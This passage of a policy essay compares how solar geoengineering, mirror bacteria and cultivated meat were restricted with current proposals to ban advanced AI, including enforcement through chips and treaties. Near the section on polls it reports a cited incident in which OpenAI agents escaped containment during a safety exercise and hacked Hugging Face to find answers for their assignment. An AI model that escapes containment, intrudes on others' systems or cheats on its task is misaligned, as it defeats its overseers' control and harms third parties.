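The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. They would not remove any carbon dioxide. If governments stopped after decades of cooling, temperatures could rise very quickly, an effect scientists call termination shock. The cooling would also be uneven and might change rainfall in countries that had no say in the decision.

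AI Impacts put the possible benefit of geoengineering in the trillions of dollars a year, but nobody can identify the people whose lives or harvests it would save. Cutting emissions is the obvious alternative, though it works slowly and costs far more. Many environmentalists oppose geoengineering partly because they fear it would give governments an excuse to cut emissions less.

### The Harvard experiment

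The physicist David Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch, both at Harvard, planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which a balloon would release up to two kilograms of powder, mainly calcium carbonate, and then fly back through the plume to measure it. The Pinatubo eruption released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, more than seven billion times as much material.

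The first SCoPEx flight, due to leave Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, was meant to test whether the balloon could carry the equipment, according to *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). It would have released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. The team suspended work in August 2023, and in 2024 Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

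Opponents stopped the experiment even though no law forbade it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues that legal bans create the circular problem AI Impacts described, because they block the experiments that could supply the missing safety evidence. It cites a list of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which researchers have completed only three.

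More small experiments would only partly solve this problem. A test with two kilograms of powder can show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but only something close to full use could show what a permanent haze would do to the Indian monsoon. The Saami Council opposed the whole aim of developing technology to manipulate the atmosphere, so even proof that the test was harmless would not have satisfied it. Mokyr described the same motive in people who oppose a harmless first step to prevent a later one.

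### Mexico and the American states

In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons in Mexico that contained a little sulphur dioxide, without asking permission. The Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. More than a year later, MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024), by a climate scientist who studies the technology, still described the Mexican restrictions as proposals. It also reported that a group of African countries called for a worldwide moratorium at a UN environment meeting in March 2024.

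Tennessee passed the first American state ban on geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Much of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government is secretly spraying. Hester and Segall estimate that about 10 per cent of Americans believe this. Harvey (2025) reports in *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering* that far-right and anti-vaccine groups were part of the campaign. Other legislators distrusted anyone who wanted to alter the weather without asking.

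Florida made violations of its ban a felony with fines of up to $100,000, required airports to file monthly reports, and set up a website where residents can report anything suspicious in the sky. The state has found no violations. Hester and Segall explain that nobody in Florida had ever done what the law forbids, so the lack of violations is not evidence of compliance.

Hester and Segall found that legislators in 38 states had introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both since 2023. Three states, about 8 per cent of those that tried, had enacted bans, even though hardly any firm or voter had a stake in solar geoengineering. Collingridge's dilemma helps to explain the failures, since few legislators see an urgent need to ban something that nobody is doing. During the debate in Louisiana, one representative complained about having to discuss things "that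 aren't real", according to SRM360, a non-profit that provides information about the technology.

Many of the bills also covered cloud seeding, in which pilots or ground crews release silver iodide into clouds to bring rain or reduce hail. Western states have used it for decades, so it has users who could object. Five of the 38 states (Idaho, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming) have active programmes, and none has enacted a ban. This is only weak evidence that existing users protect a technology, because three bans spread at random among the 38 states would have about a 65 per cent chance of missing all five.

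The state bans also have little effect on whether Americans get the benefits or suffer the harms. Particles released in the stratosphere spread around the world, so a programme run from another country would cool Florida too. Florida's voters would therefore give up little by keeping their ban.

### Private money and a weakening taboo

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is the best-funded private developer of sunlight-reflecting particles. It hopes to sell its technology to governments and has hired a Washington lobbying firm (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). For years it disclosed little, and SRM360's list of outdoor experiments gives no date or place for Stardust's tests. In May 2026 the company published details of its particles, and its chief executive promised to let outsiders check its work.

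Opponents of Harvard's SCoPEx experiment may have helped to create this situation. The experiment had an outside advisory committee and a team that intended to publish its results. After it failed, some of the work passed to a company whose investors will lose money if governments reject the technology. Publicly funded research continues, though, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes one of the agency's projects, which will send mineral dust up in a box carried by a balloon and bring it all back to the laboratory.

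Some climate experts are changing their attitudes to solar geoengineering. A few years ago hundreds of researchers signed an appeal to end public funding for the field. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says that ministries of agriculture, trade and defence are taking an interest. Nobody has proved since then that the technology is safe. The UN now accepts that the world will miss its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so greater need explains the change better than new evidence about particles does. Iklé expected need to have the same effect on attitudes to engineered crops.

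Opposition to geoengineering continues. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) argues that international law weighs against using the technology at all. Rivalry may matter more than the arguments on either side. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that a rogue actor is unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

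### What mirror life is

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, a cell in which every such molecule is reversed. In 2024, experts thought it would take at least a decade.

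In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe. The immune system recognises bacteria partly with receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) explains that these receptors might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Human enzymes would also be poor at cutting up mirror proteins, a step in producing many antibodies. Mirror bacteria could therefore multiply in people, animals and plants with little resistance. In soil and water, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them.

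Scientists once assumed that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the group concluded that the human body contains enough of them for the bacteria to grow there. Nobody can test the whole prediction without making the organism, though researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

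Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had US government funding to work towards one, but dropped the project after learning about the danger. Adamala and the others lost little by stopping, since no company had a product to sell and most of their skills were useful elsewhere. A biologist who had spent 20 years building a mirror cell, or whose company was about to sell one, might have found the warning much harder to accept.

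### Keeping the molecules without the cells

Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror proteins also seem less likely to provoke an immune response. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without any living mirror cell, so patients could get much of the benefit without most of the danger. Mirror bacteria might one day make larger molecules more cheaply, but that benefit is small compared with the possible catastrophe.

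Researchers who agree that nobody should make a living mirror cell disagree about whether anyone should make a mirror ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would help companies make mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Kurzweil had the same kind of disagreement with Joy, who wanted broader limits on research into self-copying machines.

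So far, institutions have issued more warnings than rules about mirror life. In February 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February 2026, the World Health Organization advised scientists to continue studying useful mirror molecules but to set clear limits on organisms that can copy themselves, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

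None of these steps has legal force. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. It also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major scientific organisations had not immediately adopted a moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders could prepare the way for government action.

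The 1974 halt to gene splicing also began with scientists who wanted to do the work. They could already do the experiments, so their restraint showed that they would comply. Compliance with a halt on mirror bacteria hasn't been tested this way, because nobody can make one yet. A single laboratory could also break that halt, as with the engineered plague that Joy feared.

### Cultivated meat and the farmers

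To make cultivated meat, companies grow a few animal cells in a steel tank and shape the resulting tissue into nuggets or fillets. Supporters say it could provide meat without slaughter and use much less land. It might also reduce greenhouse gas emissions, depending on how companies produce the energy and nutrients for the tanks.

Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in November 2023, with fines of up to €60,000, or more for large companies. Coldiretti, Italy's largest farmers' organisation, had campaigned for the law, and the government presented it as a defence of Italian food and farming. No company could legally sell the meat in Italy at the time, because the EU had not authorised any. The European Commission later said that Italy had passed the law before an EU review had ended, so Italian courts might refuse to apply it.

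In the United States, federal regulators cleared the first cultivated chicken for sale in June 2023. Florida's ban took effect in July 2024. By the end of 2025, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had also passed bans, and Indiana and Texas had each imposed a two-year halt. The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that represents the cultivated-meat company Upside Foods, says that farming interests lobbied for the bans in response to the federal approval, and it attributes the Texas law to intense lobbying by the cattle industry. The firm has an interest in this account because it wants judges to see the bans as protectionism, but politicians in Florida and Italy openly said that they were protecting farmers.

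But the meat industry was divided. The Meat Institute, which represents meat-packing companies, opposed Florida's bill, and two of the largest packers, Tyson and Cargill, had invested in Upside. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found that some ranchers also opposed the bans. Mokyr's account of old machinery and old skills fits this division. A packer can buy into the new technology and sell its products alongside beef, but a rancher with land and a herd would find it much harder to switch.

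### Challenges in court

Upside Foods sued Florida in August 2024 over its ban on lab-grown meat, arguing in part that federal law already regulates poultry and forbids states to add their own rules about ingredients. On 23 March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, holding that a ban on a whole product is not a rule about ingredients. Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026) reports that the court compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat.

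Upside also argues that Florida is illegally protecting its own farmers from out-of-state companies. A trial judge allowed that claim to go ahead in 2025. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, have made similar arguments against the Texas law, under which violators risk jail and fines of up to $25,000 a day. In January 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the Texas case but left the ban in force during the lawsuit, Protein Production Technology reports.

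Texas is the one state where a ban clearly took the product from existing customers. An Austin sushi restaurant began serving Wildtype's salmon in July 2025, according to FOX 4's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says*. The ban took effect on 1 September. Two months of sales at one restaurant were not enough to create an organised group of diners, so the companies have had to oppose the ban themselves.

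They are in a poor position to do so. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) attributes a collapse in investment to high costs, slow regulators, sceptical consumers and difficulty expanding production. Investors had put more than $5 billion into alternative proteins of all kinds in 2021. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, replies that costs have fallen by orders of magnitude since 2016, when a tasting of two half-nuggets cost about $15,000. Friedrich is a leading advocate of the industry, and despite the lower costs, few shops yet sell the meat even where it is legal.

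### Whether early timing explains the outcomes

| Technology | Who stood to gain | Main opponents | Substitute | Restrictions by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | People in a hotter future, a few companies | Environmental and Indigenous groups, believers in chemtrails | Cutting emissions, but slowly and at high cost | Bans in three US states |
| Mirror bacteria | Some researchers and perhaps drug companies | Scientists in the field | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Warnings and voluntary restraint |
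| Cultivated meat | Start-ups, people who object to slaughter | Livestock farmers | Ordinary meat, plant-based products | Bans in Italy and several US states |

All three technologies were easy to restrict because almost nobody would have missed them. But early timing does not explain which restrictions succeeded, since nearly all the American bills against solar geoengineering came equally early and most failed. Legislators or scientists also needed another reason to act.

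Strong opponents and weak demand explain the bans on cultivated meat better than timing does. Farmers gave politicians a reason to pass the bans, and shoppers had no reason to object because they could still buy ordinary meat. Timing did help the farmers, who acted before the companies had many customers. If cultivated meat had been cheap and popular in 2023, the same lobbying would have met much more resistance.

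Scientists gave up mirror bacteria mainly because they came to see them as extremely dangerous and could pursue many of the benefits another way. Acting early also made that decision easier. Timing mattered most for solar geoengineering, which has the largest forecast benefits and no quick substitute. A few letters were enough to stop a balloon flight in 2021, when only a university team would have lost much. The company Stardust now has investors and lobbyists, so an attempt to stop its work would show whether solar geoengineering has become harder to restrain.

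None of these restrictions has faced a strong test of durability or compliance. The two-year halts on cultivated meat in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, so legislators there will soon have to decide whether to renew them. Renewal would show little about durability if the meat were still expensive and hard to find in neighbouring states. The test would be stronger if shoppers elsewhere were buying it regularly and Texans could see that it was cheaper than beef.

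## The dispute over banning advanced AI

When Texas banned cultivated meat, one restaurant had to take cultivated salmon off its menu. A ban on using AI would meet far more resistance because more than a billion people already use it. However, campaigners mostly want to ban stronger systems that nobody has built yet. They disagree about how strong a system would have to be to fall under the ban, and the most ambitious bill in Congress might also outlaw models that people use today.

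### What the proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a statement of about thirty words. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories ranged from AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Such different people could sign partly because the statement did not specify how to define superintelligence or who would enforce the ban.

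In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

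Matching people at many tasks is a much lower standard than greatly exceeding them at nearly all. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that GPT-4 and its competitors had already matched typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. Aguirre wants a ban on superhuman systems, but a prosecutor could use that description against products sold since 2023.

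The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research and can hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models already in use. Congress could narrow the wording before any vote, but as written the bill threatens benefits that people already receive.

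Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, proposed a temporary ban on it as part of a larger bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Companies have already begun using AI to help develop better AI. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were recently improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

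Anthropic's Dario Amodei still opposes a general pause and wants Congress to control the pace instead. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise the plan he published on 30 November. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. This would lengthen a six-month interval between generations to eight or nine months.

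| Proposal | What it would stop | Effect on existing models | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | Development of superintelligence | None intended | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, any system with a precursor trait and, for a time, all advanced development | Possibly illegal even to possess | Never for the ban; when the new agency is ready for the pause |
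| Casar's narrower ban | AI that builds better AI | Legal, though perhaps not for AI research | When people have better control of the process |
| Amodei's plan | Particular models that the government judges too risky | Legal | After each 60- to 90-day wait |

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. An audit costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but it would ruin a company with $20 million. Amodei's proposals are for the companies with the most advanced models, and whether small companies would have to pay depends on where Congress sets the threshold. Even if Amodei's motives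 are selfish, a law is easier to pass when the largest companies in an industry want it.

People who fear advanced AI also disagree about how far to restrict it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone. He would consider a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years.

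### Congress and the companies

Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December. Sanders gave a speech that day to revive interest in it and plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Curi (2026) adds in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* that Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected senator, has backed similar proposals.

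A Democratic majority will decide which bills get a vote, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. President Trump could then veto a bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Bush's vetoes held up stem-cell funding until the next president took office, and the sponsors of an AI ban may likewise have to wait for the 2028 election.

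Casar thinks a ban on self-improving AI could attract some Republicans, and there is a little evidence for this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from regulating AI, a defeat that Lawfare examined in a podcast. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* mentions a draft AI bill by a Democrat and a Republican. But senators who want states to be able to regulate AI may not support banning it.

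Several AI companies have asked for limits, although Wilson's account of regulation implies that they would fight any limits because they would bear most of the cost. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their plan, companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

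These companies are much like sprinters who would rather not take drugs but fear losing to someone who does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei now argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The same wish for a rule that binds every rival has helped keep doping bans in place in sport.

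A slower race is very different from a ban. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a company filing, that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large is counting on selling better models than today's. If Congress froze the technology, competitors would catch up and prices would fall, so even a ban that spared existing products could ruin the companies that make them. German utilities could fall back on their coal plants when the government closed their reactors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business.

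Some of the industry's money already goes toward fighting regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from investors and technology executives. Brockman was among its early donors. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores told The Ezra Klein Show that the fund wanted to hurt him so badly that when anyone proposed AI regulation in future, "politicians run in the other direction". Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so companies have funded both sides, as they did over cultivated meat.

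Some employees also disagree with their employers. Cappelletti names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among those who publicly endorsed the Sanders bill. They resemble the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria, whose warnings carried weight because they knew the work and had wanted to do it. But the biologists could stop the work by agreeing among themselves, while an engineer who leaves an AI company can expect to be replaced. Politicians also do not always welcome warnings from the industry. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers have come to see AI leaders as a political liability.

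### What the polls measured

Americans in both parties are uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that 64 per cent of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), Our World in Data found this to be true in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

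None of these questions was about a ban. People who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down, and "somewhat concerned" covers anything from mild worry to dread. The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question in a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and the question did not mention anything respondents would have to give up.

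A fairer test would name a benefit and a ban in the same question, such as whether the government should forbid stronger AI even if that delayed a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Gallup asked a weaker version in 2025, and about 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But slower progress is easy to accept when nobody says what it would delay. People's choices between embryos differed from their stated opinions about testing, and support for an AI ban might shrink in the same way once people saw what they would give up.

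It is also uncertain how many people would vote on the issue. Through 2025, hardly any Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have since become an election issue. Giella reports that 70 per cent of Americans oppose building one in their area, nearly half of them strongly, and that voters in November's midterm elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Politicians had noticed by September, when, according to Cappelletti, possible presidential candidates rushed to publish AI plans.

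Those votes show that anger about AI can influence how people vote, but they are weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence is politically possible. Such measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong, and a town that refuses a data centre keeps its access to AI services. European governments made a similar choice when they banned the growing of genetically engineered crops but kept importing animal feed made from them. People who live near a proposed data centre also know who will suffer from the noise and the demand for power and water, whereas the dangers of superintelligence, like its benefits, are forecasts with no identifiable victims yet.

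A serious accident could change that. Sanders has cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Common Dreams describes the Sanders bill as a response to lapses like this at several companies. The incident alarmed specialists but did not frighten whole countries as Chernobyl did, and even Chernobyl led Italy to give up only 5 per cent of its electricity.

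### Benefits people have and benefits they expect

AI today looks more like genetically engineered insulin than genetically engineered maize, because its users notice what it does for them. Diabetics notice the benefit of insulin, whereas people who eat cornflakes don't notice any benefit from engineered maize. AI's most impressive results have a smaller constituency, since few voters would notice if it stopped proving mathematical conjectures.

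A ban limited to stronger systems would leave existing AI in place, so its opponents would have to rely on promises of future benefits. The largest promise is longer life. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that faster AI progress would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one. He says a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved.

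That figure is too high, since about 62 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 650 million in a decade. Barnett's conclusion still holds if AI would prevent most of those deaths, because one percentage point of the world's population is only about 82 million people. But if AI would prevent one death in ten during the decade, the delay would lead to 65 million deaths and save an expected 82 million lives. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI would cure people, which nobody knows.

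Iklé thought no democratic government could oppose longer, healthier lives. The promise that advanced AI will cure diseases is the closest thing to a test of that claim, and polls suggest it has moved few voters so far. The campaign for stem-cell research had patients who knew which treatment they were waiting for, and some were famous. But a person with Alzheimer's cannot say which banned AI system would have produced a cure, or whether a permitted one will produce it instead. Public opinion could shift quickly if a company announced that its next model had designed a promising drug and that the law prevented the model's release.

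With AI, visible success of that kind can strengthen the case for a ban, although on the proof view it should end one. In a comment added in March, Barnett wrote that the utility of general-purpose AI agents "is precisely what makes them risky". An agent that can find a flaw in software can repair it or exploit it. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards, although the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. By contrast, people feared insulin-making bacteria less as the bacteria worked better.

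A ban on heritable editing can delay proof of its safety for decades, whereas programmers learn within hours whether a new AI model writes better code. AI companies also earn money from each generation of models while they build the next, and Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development.

### Where to draw the line

Aguirre offers the most developed answer to the argument from promised benefits. He imagines a gate between the frontier models of early 2024 and systems well beyond them. Systems outside the gate could escape human control, while those inside would be disruptive but manageable. He argues that humanity can get "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI" from systems inside the gate. He says many of the benefits that only superhuman systems could bring are also dangerous. On this view, the public would give up little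 by closing the gate, because weaker AI is a substitute for superintelligence.

Narrow systems are part of the substitute. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else, so it helps biologists without threatening to replace them. When a reader made this point to Barnett, he replied that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general agents able to do many different jobs. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large liquid helium plants.

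The scanner example supports Barnett's claim that medicine needs more than biological insight. It also suggests that a superintelligence would have to wait for factories, clinical trials and trained staff, so its cures might come later than he hopes. Neither side can measure how much of the benefit a ban would block, so voters would have to trust someone's estimate.

The other difficulty is that the frontier has moved. In February 2024 Aguirre wrote that no neural network could carry out careful and reliable formal reasoning through many steps. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If governments had imposed a ban when he asked, people would have lost these results and perhaps much of the software that AI agents now write. A ban set at the frontier of December 2026 would preserve all of that and prevent only later advances. Each year that a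 ban is delayed, AI delivers more of the promised benefits, and the limit has to be set higher to preserve them. Collingridge's dilemma usually takes decades to play out, as it did with nuclear power, but with AI it has taken less than three years.

Nobody knows whether the danger begins just beyond today's models, begins far beyond them, or has already begun. But laws often use partly arbitrary limits. The EU's 2026 law on edited plants caps the number of DNA changes, even though one more change would not by itself make a plant dangerous. That limit is workable because anyone can count the changes. It is much harder to measure whether an AI has "capabilities that match or exceed" those of humans, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

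Aguirre therefore proposed to limit computing power, which officials can measure. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and suggested that AI might begin to surpass people, rather than compete with them, at around that number. The number has turned out to be a poor guide. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms had improved them more than bigger computers had. Lawmakers can thus choose a limit on computing power, which is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, or a limit based on the danger itself, which is hard to check.

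### Chips and copies

Even so, most writers who consider a ban impossible overestimate how hard it would be to enforce one on training large models, because training them takes so much computing power. Chips are a bottleneck for this training, as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons. A chip of the kind companies used in GPT-4's day could perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and perhaps a third of that in practice. One such chip would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. To finish in three months, a company would need about 13,000 chips, and a building and power supply large enough to run them. Only a few firms can make such chips or afford so many, so inspectors would have a short list of places to visit.

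Computing power becomes less of a bottleneck as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. After three years at that rate, the same result would take 216 times less computing, and about 60 of the old chips could do the work in three months. Many university departments could house that many. Heninger fairly points out that algorithms would improve more slowly under a ban, because fewer people would be working on them. A superintelligence would presumably also need much more computing power than GPT-4 did, at least at first. But a government that kept its computing limit fixed would gradually lose control of what people could build below it, which is why Barnett thought a very long ban might require a global police state.

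Copies of finished models are harder to control than the training of new ones. Aguirre notes that starting from an existing model takes considerably less computing than building one from scratch. Anyone can download some models, store them on a few disks and remove their safeguards. A law against possessing them would face the same problem as the failed American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Reactors and cloned embryos can't be copied this easily. The Sanders bill would therefore be easier to enforce against companies planning their next large model than against people who already have a forbidden one.

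Casar's narrower ban poses a different detection problem. The forbidden activity would take place inside companies that legally own the chips and the models, and an engineer who asks AI to fix a training program is arguably already using AI to improve AI. Inspectors would have to decide how much help is too much, and Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies might give them the information to do so. The public would probably not notice any loss from the ban, which was also the attraction of Kurzweil's rule against self-copying machines.

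### Rival countries

AI differs from nearly all the biotechnology in the record because it is subject to military rivalry. A government might fear defeat if a rival had AI that could design weapons or break into its networks, whereas no country feared defeat because a neighbour planted engineered maize or edited embryos. Chinese companies are only some months behind the leading American ones, and Cappelletti notes that one of the main arguments against the Sanders bill is that China would keep developing AI.

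The strength of that argument depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100 points and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If its rivals stop, going ahead alone is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If its rivals continue, stopping means losing the race and removes only the danger its own programme adds. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has good reason to want a joint ban and much less reason to adopt one alone. This reasoning is consistent with Marcus's objection to a unilateral ban and with the conditions that Hassabis and Amodei attached to a pause.

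Trade could ease the economic pressure on smaller countries. Italy refused nuclear reactors for decades and bought French electricity. Similarly, a country that banned AI development could rent foreign models. The United States has less use for this option because it is home to the leading companies. A national ban would also do little to protect a country from a superintelligence built elsewhere, just as Florida's ban on geoengineering would not keep out particles released abroad.

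The Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty is an encouraging precedent because two hostile governments gave up weapons they already had. But it let each side send inspectors to count the other's missiles and watch crews destroy them. The biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, had no inspectors. An AI ban would be harder to monitor than the missile treaty but easier than the biological weapons treaty. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so foreign inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves.
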